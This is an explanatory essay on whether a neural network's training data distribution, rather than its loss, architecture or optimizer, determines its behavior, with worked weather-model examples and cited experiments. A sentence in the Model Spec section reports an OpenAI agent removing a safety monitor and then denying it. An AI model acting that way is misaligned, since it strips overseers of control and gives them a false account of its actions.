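# Training data distribution as the operative specification of a neural network

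## The claim and the parts of a training run

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on a collection of examples. Some researchers hold that the examples matter far more than the rest of the procedure, so people who want to predict how a trained network will behave should study its training data before its design or the rule that scored it. On this view, the network's real specification is its training data distribution, which is the probabilities with which different examples appear in training.

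The bluntest statement of the view is a short blog post from June 2023, James Betker's *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker (2023) wrote that pretty much every model trained on the same dataset, with enough weights and training time, ends up at the same point. In image generation, Betker reported, large convolutional networks, which compute on small neighborhoods of pixels, produce the same images as large transformers, which cut the picture into patches and let every patch draw on every other. Betker reported the same of diffusion, which starts from noise and cleans it up over many steps, and autoregressive sampling, which produces an image piece by piece. Betker concluded that a model's behavior does not come from its architecture, its optimizer or its hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step):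 "It’s determined by your dataset, nothing else." A name like ChatGPT or Claude would then refer to a dataset and not to a set of weights.

The post contains no paired images, similarity scores or other measurements, no count of the runs and no list of what stayed fixed between them, so it is testimony, though from someone well placed to see the pattern. The claim covers only networks that are large enough and trained for long enough, so a small or briefly trained network that behaves oddly is not a counterexample. The claim is also broader than Betker's list of irrelevant factors suggests. Diffusion and autoregressive models are usually trained with different loss functions, so if they really do produce the same pictures, the loss function is as irrelevant as the architecture. The observation can't show that the models would also agree on requests nobody tried.

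### The parts of a training run

Suppose a weather service wants a very small language model to finish the sentence "The sky today is". The service has 100 old bulletins containing those words. In 70 of them the next word is "blue" and in 30 it is "grey". The bulletins are the dataset, a finite sample from the training data distribution. That distribution gives "blue" a probability of about 0.7.

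Each example has a label, the answer that training treats as right. Here the label is the next word, which is already in the text. For other tasks, people have to supply it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues) gives the example of a device that listens for the word "Alexa". Nobody knows how to write a program that picks the word out of raw audio, but people recognize it easily, so they can collect recordings, mark the ones that contain it, and use training to find the program.

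The loss function scores one output against one training example. Language models mostly use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the weather model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3, its loss is 0.36 on a bulletin that continues with "blue" and 1.20 on one that continues with "grey". The architecture is the layout of the network's computations, such as a transformer or a convolutional network. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights to reduce the loss. It is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a few examples at a time and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss on them. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, lists much the same parts: an optimization algorithm, a cost function, a model and a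 dataset.

That recipe leaves out the seed, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights, data order or sampling noise. The omission matters here because when two runs differ only in their seed and produce models that behave differently, the data distribution cannot be the reason.

Training does not minimize the loss on any single example. It minimizes the training objective, which is the loss function averaged over the training data distribution:

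$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, $y$ for the label, $\ell$ for the loss function and $D$ for the training data distribution. For the weather model the average is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or about 0.61. In a rainier town, 20 bulletins in 100 might continue with "blue" and 80 with "grey". With the same loss function and weights, the average would then be 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 1.20, or about 1.03, and training would start moving the weights toward different values. The objective is this average, so it includes the data as well as the loss function. An argument over whether "the data" or "the objective" explains a model's behavior therefore compares a part with the whole. The useful comparison is between the data and the loss function. People in the field use "loss" for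 both the loss function and the average, which makes the two comparisons easy to confuse.

Large language models go through this process more than once. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The weather service might write a few hundred questions ("Do I need an umbrella?"), each with a good answer, and continue training on this new data with the same cross-entropy loss function. Post-training can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program rates them, and the optimizer makes highly rated answers more probable.

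*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI alignment, argues that all the main post-training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by modifying the "effective data distribution" that the model meets in training. This is plainly right for the umbrella questions. For reinforcement learning, the claim depends heavily on the word "effective", because the examples are the model's own outputs and the rating determines how each one counts. The paper concedes that the model and the data shape each other in this setting. The ratings could be counted as data by calling them a sort of label, but if the term keeps being stretched in this way, every change to training becomes a change of data and no experiment could contradict the claim. The claim is worth testing only if "data" means the examples and their labels.

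### Intended and operative specification

In ordinary software, a specification is a description people use to judge whether a system is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* takes its definition from the philosopher Raymond Turner: "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Its example is a phone app that filters out calls from call centers. The specification requires a blacklist of numbers, regular updates to the list, and a check of every incoming call against it. If a blacklisted number gets through, the app is at fault and needs repair. Turner contrasts this with a scientific model, which may contain exactly the same information, but which people correct when it disagrees with the system it describes.

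A network's intended specification is what its developers want it to do. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, and on October 29, 2026 reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as a public account of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that the Spec is "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for human readers and usually written to be up to three months ahead of what the models do.

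The company also listed four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, which is the only one of the four problems that waiting for the next model would fix. Training may also accidentally teach something inconsistent with the Spec, and it can never cover every situation that users will produce. Finally, a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

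Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, roughly measure the gap between the Spec and how models behave. Their test has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec, and an automated grader scores each reply from 1 to 7, with 6 and 7 counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures are uncertain because OpenAI wrote some of the rules after training the older models, the prompts are everyday requests that don't try to trick the model, and the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also scored highest. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI was still saying in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so.

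A document like this can affect a model only through something that happens in training. The operative specification is whatever in the training process determines what the model does. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* distinguishes three related kinds of specification: an ideal specification that perfectly matches the creators' wishes, a design specification that they actually use to build the system, and a revealed specification that best describes how the finished system behaves. The operative specification is not quite any of these. Unlike a revealed specification, which summarizes behavior after the fact, it is supposed to cause that behavior, so someone could in principle inspect it before the model exists.

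By Turner's test, though, "specification" is a slightly odd word for the data distribution. If the weather model one day answers "green", its owners will call the model broken, but a researcher who had said that the bulletins determine the model's behavior will have to admit that they did not. The statement that the data distribution is the operative specification is therefore a scientific hypothesis, which researchers must reject when a trained network behaves differently.

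The word "specification" has stuck partly because engineers do write datasets to serve as one. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, gave the idea its best-known form in the 2017 essay "Software 2.0". As Boykis (2017) summarized it in *Data ex machina*, programmers in the old style write explicit instructions, while in the new style people state some constraints on the program they want, such as a dataset of inputs paired with the right outputs, and a computer searches for weights that satisfy them. Full Stack Deep Learning's lecture notes, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), summarize the new division of labor as "2.0 programmers label data". The abstract of a Karpathy talk, reproduced in Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, says more carefully that curated datasets "indirectly influence the code".

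Even in 2017, Karpathy gave the dataset only as an example of a constraint, and his emphasis has since moved toward objectives. In a November 2025 restatement that Willison (2025) reposted, Karpathy wrote of specifying objectives such as classification accuracy and reward functions. He named verifiability, meaning whether an automatic process can score each attempt, as the best predictor of what a network can learn. This change fits a period in which reinforcement learning had become a larger part of training. It also suggests that "the dataset is the specification" began as a description of learning from labeled examples, and that applying it to everything developers now do to a model requires an argument.

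### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a model is its data can mean different things, and evidence against one version of the claim may not count against another.

The weak version is that among models sharing a loss function, differences in data explain most of the differences in behavior. It allows architecture, optimizer and seed to have some effect. To test it, an experimenter would train several architectures on each of several datasets, then compare how much behavior changes when only the data varies with how much it changes when only the architecture varies. If changing the architecture or seed regularly affected behavior as much as changing the data, the weak version would be false, and so would the stronger ones. Choosing changes of comparable size is difficult. Comparing the effect of replacing an entire body of text with the effect of adjusting one optimizer setting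 would always favor data. A fairer test would use the range of choices that developers face in practice.

According to the middle version, someone who knows the training data distribution can predict how the model will behave. The predictor may compute any statistic of the data, including patterns no human reader would notice, but must make the prediction before seeing the model. Evidence against this version would be models that were trained on the same data with the same loss function but behave differently on inputs people care about. Such cases are possible in principle because of underspecification, which means that many functions fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs.

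Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a further difficulty, which would remain even if the data singled out one best behavior. They consider two solutions that a network might learn: a simple one, $u$, that fits the data slightly worse, and a complex one, $v$, that fits it better and is what the developers wanted. In Bayesian statistics, where one asks how probable each solution is given $n$ examples, a result of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe implies that the simple solution stays more probable as long as

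$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)}{\ell_n(u)-\ell_n(v)}$$

where $\ell_n$ is a solution's average loss on the examples and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Say the complex solution saves 0.01 of loss per example and is 5 units more complex. The ratio on the right is 500, and the simple, unwanted solution is the favorite until the dataset reaches roughly 4,200 examples. The distribution is the same throughout; only the size of the sample drawn from it changes. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and the paper offers the parallel as a hypothesis, with some support from small transformers that first approached a simpler solution and later left it for a more complex one. A defender of the middle version can reply that the predictor should know the sample size too. That is fair enough, but the predictor would also need $\lambda$, which depends on the architecture as well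 as on the data.

The strong version replaces the distribution with its depicted content, meaning what a competent reader would say the data shows or describes, and adds that nothing else matters. Anyone who reads through a dataset, finds nothing objectionable, and therefore expects a well-behaved model relies on the claim about content. Betker states the "nothing else" claim forcefully but does not hold the one about content. The post says that models learn which photographs people are likely to take and which words they commonly write, and hardly any reader would list these regularities among the things a dataset depicts. On content, Betker is therefore closer to the middle version.

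Different evidence would also count against each part of the strong version. Evidence against the part about content would be two datasets that careful readers describe in the same way but that produce models with clearly different behavior, or a dataset in which readers find nothing relevant to a trait that the model then acquires. The claim that "nothing else matters" is easier to refute, because it would take only one repeatable case in which changing the loss function or architecture, with the data fixed, changes how a large, fully trained model behaves.

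## Why one loss function produces different models from different data

All three versions of the claim rely on an argument about where a loss function has its lowest point. For cross-entropy it goes like this:

1. Training finds the weights that make the average loss over the training data distribution as small as possible.
2. With cross-entropy, that average is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.
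3. Different data has different frequencies, so the same loss function leads to different models.
4. Many other loss functions have their lowest point in the same place, so a developer who swaps one of them for cross-entropy gets the same model from the same data.

The statements about lowest points are theorems. The statement about what training finds is an idealization, and most of the argument's troubles start there.

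### The lowest point of cross-entropy

Take one input, such as "The sky today is". Write $q(y)$ for the share of the training data in which label $y$ follows it, and $p(y)$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$. The average cross-entropy on this input splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence from data to model}}$$

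The entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are. It does not depend on the model's probabilities, so training cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data's frequencies. Averaging both parts over all the inputs in the data gives the whole training objective. Its ideal minimizer is the data's conditional distribution, which gives the frequencies of the labels for each input.

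In the rainier town, where 20 of every 100 bulletins continue with "blue", the model that still gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 1.03. Of this, 0.50 is entropy, which even a perfect model of that town would incur, and 0.53 is divergence. In the original town, the same model has no divergence, so its loss of 0.61 is all entropy. Someone who knew only that the weather service used cross-entropy could not predict which color the model would favor.

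It is almost trivial that one loss function produces different models from different data, since the loss can't be computed without labels. The effect of changing the loss function while keeping the data fixed is less obvious.

### Loss functions that share a minimizer

The general theory comes from weather forecasting and statistics. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) consider a forecaster who is rewarded according to her stated probabilities and the outcome. The scoring rule is strictly proper if she maximizes her expected reward only by stating her true belief. Reversing the sign of such a rule gives a loss function whose expected value is minimized only by the true distribution. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. The Brier score, which is squared error applied to probabilities, and the spherical score,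 which depends on the angle between the forecast and the outcome, are also strictly proper. There are infinitely many others, because every bounded, strictly convex function of the probabilities generates one.

Suppose an event happens in 70% of cases and the model must state its probability, $p$. The average squared error is $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The average log loss is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is also lowest at 0.7, where $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$ and the slope is zero. The average absolute error is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p$, or $0.7 - 0.4p$, which falls steadily until $p = 1$. Stating the true probability of 0.7 gives an average absolute error of 0.42, while wrongly stating certainty gives only 0.30.

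| Loss function | Best answer if the event happens in 70% of cases | In 60% | In 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (cross-entropy) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Squared error | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero-one loss (right or wrong) | anything above 0.5 | anything above 0.5 | anything below 0.5 |

Log loss and squared error lead to the same answer on the same data, so only a change in the data changes the answer. With absolute error, the answer depends only on which outcome is more common, so a change in an outcome's frequency from 70% to 60% has no effect, but a change from 51% to 49% reverses the answer. Gneiting and Raftery class the linear score, which for a yes-or-no event is absolute error with the sign reversed, as improper despite its intuitive appeal. Zero-one loss, which depends only on whether the outcome forecast as most likely occurred, is proper but not strictly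 proper. An honest forecast gets the best expected score under this rule, but so do many exaggerated ones, so something other than the data and the loss must determine which of the tied answers the model gives.

A weather model trained with absolute error on the original bulletins would therefore always write "blue", while one trained with cross-entropy and sampled according to its probabilities would write "grey" three times in ten. Predicting what the model will write requires knowing which loss function the service used as well as what the bulletins contain.

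Squared error is strictly proper for the probability of a yes-or-no event, but when a model predicts a quantity with a single number, average squared error is lowest at the mean, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The model would therefore give the same forecast for a town where every day is 15 degrees and a town that alternates between 10 and 20.

For language models, cross-entropy is more practical than the Brier and spherical scores because it needs only the probability of the text that actually occurred. The other two need the probabilities of all possible texts, which are far too many to list. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by applying those scores to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If every next-token distribution matches the data, their product matches the data for whole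 texts too, so scoring each token has the same minimizer as scoring whole texts.

### What the argument assumes

The network must have the **capacity** to represent the data's frequencies. Otherwise, what it learns depends on the loss function as well as the data. If an event happens 10% of the time, predicting 0.1 minimizes both squared error and log loss. But if a model can output only 0 or 0.25, squared error is lower at 0, which is closer to 0.1, while log loss is lower at 0.25, because log loss is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that then happens.

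**Optimization.** Training must reach the minimum of the loss, and experiments by Shao and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it does. They trained translation and summarization models from scratch with the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The logarithmic score did best and the Brier score worst, although all three have the same minimizer. This may be partly because the training settings came from earlier work with the logarithmic score. Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, on 52,000 examples of instructions with answers. Using the Brier score instead of cross-entropy raised its English-to-German translation result from 25.4 to 29.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. In a smaller translation model, fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score improved both of those scores while sharply worsening the logarithmic score.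 None of the scores could have improved if the model had already been at their shared minimum, so it must have started some way from that minimum.

Loss functions minimized by the same prediction can also differ in how strongly they penalize departures from it. Shao and colleagues consider 100 possible labels, where the correct prediction gives one label a probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. A model that gives the most likely label a probability of 1 incurs an infinite penalty under log loss. Under the spherical score it loses only 0.0001, so training would do little to correct it.

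The dataset must be large enough to represent the distribution, because the network is trained only on a sample. If an input appears once in the sample, its label has a sample frequency of 100% for that input, and a large network can reproduce that frequency by memorizing the label.

The objective averages the loss over the inputs in the data. An input with zero probability adds nothing to this average, so the model can give any answer to it without changing the loss.

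Real models satisfy these conditions imperfectly, but some consequences of the argument still hold. One is that a model should be calibrated, meaning that it is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, which have only been through pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

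Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes any improvement in calibration that the network can easily learn, even if it doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. For example, if a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, the divergence formula shows that lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss by about 0.02 per question. The assumption seems reasonable, and it also explains an exception. Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, presumably because a model cannot predict how its answers will be distributed before it has done the reasoning.

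Calibration is a much weaker property than matching the data, though. A forecaster in the original town who says "70% blue" every day is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular day.

### The random-label experiment

The best-known demonstration that one loss function can produce very different networks comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and kept the network, loss function and training settings the same. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100% accuracy on its training images with either set of labels. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. On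 ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes, with no adjustment to its settings.

Only the labels had changed, and the network memorized instead of generalizing. This strongly supports the premise that the loss function leaves behavior open. But the experiment also shows that "distribution" can be the wrong word for what a network fits. If the labels are random, each class has a probability of 10% whatever the picture shows, so the ideal minimizer would assign 10% to each class for every picture, at a loss of about 2.3. However, the researchers had drawn the random labels once and kept them fixed, so the network saw the same arbitrary pairs on every pass and could drive its loss almost to zero by learning them individually. Fresh random labels on each pass would have pushed it toward 10% each. The network had fitted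 the dataset, which in this case requires the opposite behavior from fitting the distribution it came from.

In the true-label runs, a network able to memorize random labels could also have memorized the true ones and then failed on new images. The memorizing solution and the one that generalizes both fit the training data perfectly, so neither the data nor the loss function explains why training found the one that generalizes. Architecture is part of the explanation. In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network also reached 100% accuracy on the true training labels but only 52% on new images, about 33 points below Inception.

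In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that a popular explanation, that training tends to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, explains less than it seems to. Classical learning theory has theorems connecting simplicity to generalization, but they concern the simplicity of the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the one function the learner chose, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting this to good performance on new data. Whatever the tendency turns out to be, it comes from the network and the training method at least as much as from the examples.

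A network trained on random labels still learns from its inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help a network learn a later task, because the network picks up properties of the images.

### Weighting an example and repeating it

A sceptic could object that "the data" and "the loss function" are not separate things, so it makes no sense to ask which of them matters more. Developers often multiply the loss on some examples to make them count for more, a practice known as importance weighting. (These multipliers have nothing to do with the network's own weights.) Multiplying the loss looks like a change to the loss function. But if outcome $y$ has frequency $q(y)$ and multiplier $w(y)$, then

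$$\sum_y w(y)\,q(y)\,\ell(y) \;=\; W\sum_y \frac{w(y)\,q(y)}{W}\,\ell(y), \qquad W=\sum_y w(y)\,q(y)$$

and the right-hand side is the ordinary loss on a dataset with frequencies $w(y)q(y)/W$, times a constant that does not affect where the minimum lies. In the original town, a multiplier of 7/3 on the "grey" bulletins turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.7 and 0.7. The best answer becomes 0.5, exactly as if the archive had been split evenly. The service could achieve the same with a photocopier, by making seven copies of each "grey" bulletin and three of each "blue" one, for 210 of each.

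In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that multiplying the loss on rare examples is equivalent to repeating those examples when every update uses the whole dataset. They studied multilingual models, whose training data can be very unbalanced. One standard web collection has 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili. Ordinary training uses only a few examples per update, so a rare example with a large multiplier causes occasional large changes to the model, while repeated copies cause frequent small ones. In a translation experiment with Czech and Romanian, the variance in update size was 2.25 with multipliers and 0.62 with repeated sampling. The model trained with repetition learned faster but overfitted the rare language more easily. With enough training, both methods reached the same loss on held-out text.

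The service could also balance its archive by discarding 40 of the 70 "blue" bulletins, which would again make the target 0.5 but leave a smaller sample. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which analyzes retraining a network's last layer, finds that discarding does as well as weighting only when there are few parameters per example. As the number of parameters per example grows, discarding does increasingly worse.

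Deep networks complicate the equivalence further. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, varying the loss weights from 256 to 1 in favor of one animal to 256 to 1 in favor of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the answer, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their seed. A 65,000-fold change in relative weight evidently affected the answers no more than a change of seed, although the comparison is a little unfair because each weighted model's answer was a majority vote over nine seeds. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on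 Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and came to the same conclusion.

Multipliers set how much each example's errors count, so their effect fades when a network can classify every training image correctly and has no errors to trade off. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed the theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) traced the fading to the shape of cross-entropy in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Once the network classifies an example correctly, its loss on that example shrinks exponentially with the margin, which is the right class's score minus the wrong one's. Increasing the margin by 5.5 therefore cancels a multiplier of 256, and a difference of 5.5 becomes negligible as training keeps increasing the margins. Wang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a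 loss that shrinks more slowly, like one divided by the margin. The multipliers then kept their effect, and accuracy on new data rose by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

The effect of repeating examples would fade, just as the effect of weighting them does. Wang and colleagues point out that repeating an example a whole number of times is identical to multiplying its weight by that number, and for a linear classifier, extra copies of a point do not change the final boundary. Removing examples of one class did have a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. They suggest that the solution may depend on where the training examples lie and not on how densely they are packed. If so, the operative specification for networks of this kind is the set of examples that appear at all rather than their distribution, because the probabilities attached to them make no difference in the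 end.

That conclusion has limits. Byrd and Lipton found that some common additions to training, such as a penalty on large weights, restored part of the effect, and that a text model needed over 100 passes through the data before its results settled, when three or four are normal. The conclusion also does not apply to the weather model. Its archive contains the same input with two different labels, so no network can get every bulletin right, and the proportions of those labels still matter however long training lasts. Much of language modeling is more like the bulletins than the cats and dogs, because most sentence openings have many possible continuations.

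The boundary between loss and data also depends on how one treats the labels. Developers usually treat label smoothing, which mixes each label with a small share of all the others, as an adjustment to the loss. With cross-entropy and a share of 10%, it has the same minimizer as training on a dataset with a random tenth of its labels replaced by random ones. Label smoothing can therefore be described as a change to the loss or to the data, and the trained model will be the same either way. Likewise, someone who thinks of labels as part of the task could describe the random-label experiment as a change of objective with the images held fixed.

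The distinction is still meaningful despite this objection. If "data" covers the examples, their labels and how often each appears, then importance weighting is a change of data, however it is coded. Replacing squared error with absolute error is not a change of data, because no copying or weighting of the bulletins will make 0.7 the single best answer under absolute error. The minimum is at 0 or 1 except in an exact tie. Relabeling every bulletin "0.7" would work, but the developer would have to know the answer first.

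### Reinforcement learning

So far the examples have existed before training began. In reinforcement learning they are the model's own outputs, and the rating of an output $x$ is its reward, $r(x)$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that if reward is all that counts, the ideal result is a model that produces its single highest-reward output every time. This is so even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$:

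$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof resembles the one for cross-entropy. The objective can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is a constant minus a divergence, so it is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

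Suppose the weather model starts at 0.7 for "blue" and 0.3 for "grey", and an editor gives "grey" a reward of 1 and "blue" a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, "blue" stays at 0.7 and "grey" becomes 0.3 × 2.718, or 0.815. Dividing both by their sum, 1.515, gives 46% "blue" and 54% "grey". This model scores 0.42 on the objective. The starting model scores 0.30, and a model that always writes "grey" scores −0.20 because the penalty exceeds its reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model writes "grey" 99.99% of the time.

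The factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ acts as an importance weight. Cross-entropy training on an archive of 46% "blue" and 54% "grey" bulletins would have the same optimum, and there the "effective data distribution" of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues has an exact meaning. But no such archive exists to inspect, and $\beta$, which moved the share of "grey" from 54% to 99.99%, is not a property of any examples. Reinforcement learning also minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction from supervised training. Supervised training averages over the data, so it penalizes a model for missing anything the data contains, whereas reinforcement learning averages over the model's outputs, so a model that cannot match the whole target may fit only part of it.

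The formula also predicts that the model's probabilities will depart from the frequencies in the pretraining data. If raters give a reward of 1 to the model's most likely answer, a confidence of 70% becomes 86% at $\beta = 1$, although the answer is correct no more often. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes better calibration in base models than in instruction-tuned ones as a consistent finding.

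A harder problem for the claim is that the model generates its own training data. At the start, three in ten of the weather model's outputs are "grey". That share rises during training, so later updates use a different mix of examples from earlier ones. Nobody can write down the distribution in advance, because it depends on each update, and the updates depend on which outputs the model happened to sample.

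Chance can therefore decide what the model learns. Suppose one output has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 20, while every other output has a reward of zero. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives this output 99.8% of the final probability. But a run that samples 100,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of never producing it, in which case training never rewards it. Developers also often stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

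Under reinforcement learning, the claim holds mostly for the starting point. Pretraining data shapes $\pi_0$, and $\pi_0$ multiplies everything in the formula, so an output that the starting model almost never produces needs an enormous reward, and some luck, to become common. Predicting the trained model also requires knowing the reward for outputs that nobody has written yet, the value of $\beta$, and when training stops.

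## Experiments that vary data, loss and architecture separately

Comparing released models reveals little about which part of training matters most. Two models from different companies usually differ in data, architecture, size, optimizer and training time, so a difference in behavior could come from any of them.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested image classifiers on unusual pictures of familiar objects, such as sketches and artworks. When the researchers trained a standard transformer and a convolutional network of similar size on the same images, the convolutional network did better at every dataset size from about 120,000 to 2.4 million images. At the largest size it got 70% of the unusual pictures right, and the transformer got 58%. The researchers also tested more than 650 released classifiers, and in that collection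 transformers did better. They made up 60 of the 100 best models and convolutional networks made up the other 40, although the collection contained nearly twice as many convolutional networks. The released transformers probably did well because of newer designs and pretraining methods, and counting released models can't separate those effects from the effect of the basic architecture.

A controlled comparison changes one part of training, keeps everything else the same and retrains the network from scratch. Even then, one of the two networks usually performs better overall, so researchers also need to compare them at equal accuracy or equal loss. Otherwise they may mistake a better-trained network for one that has learned something different.

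### Why CLIP coped with unfamiliar images

The clearest early test to separate the effects of data and loss concerned CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Its contrastive loss is low when a picture and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

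CLIP kept its accuracy unusually well on new kinds of images. Most models trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in almost the same way as the original, but CLIP models score only about 6 points lower.

A raw score on the new images is a poor measure of this ability, because any model that gets better at ImageNet tends to get better at ImageNetV2 too. Researchers therefore use effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new images beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

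$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models that predicts $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from $\mathrm{acc}_1$. Suppose ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNetV2. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points. An ordinary model could also reach 69% on ImageNetV2 by improving on ImageNet, but the accuracy predicted by $\beta$ would rise too, so its effective robustness would stay near zero.

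In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Size was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness.

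To test the effects of captions and the contrastive loss, the researchers built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Each of these images had both a caption and a class label, so they could train the same convolutional network on the same images using either captions with the contrastive loss or class labels with cross-entropy. On most of the new test sets, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

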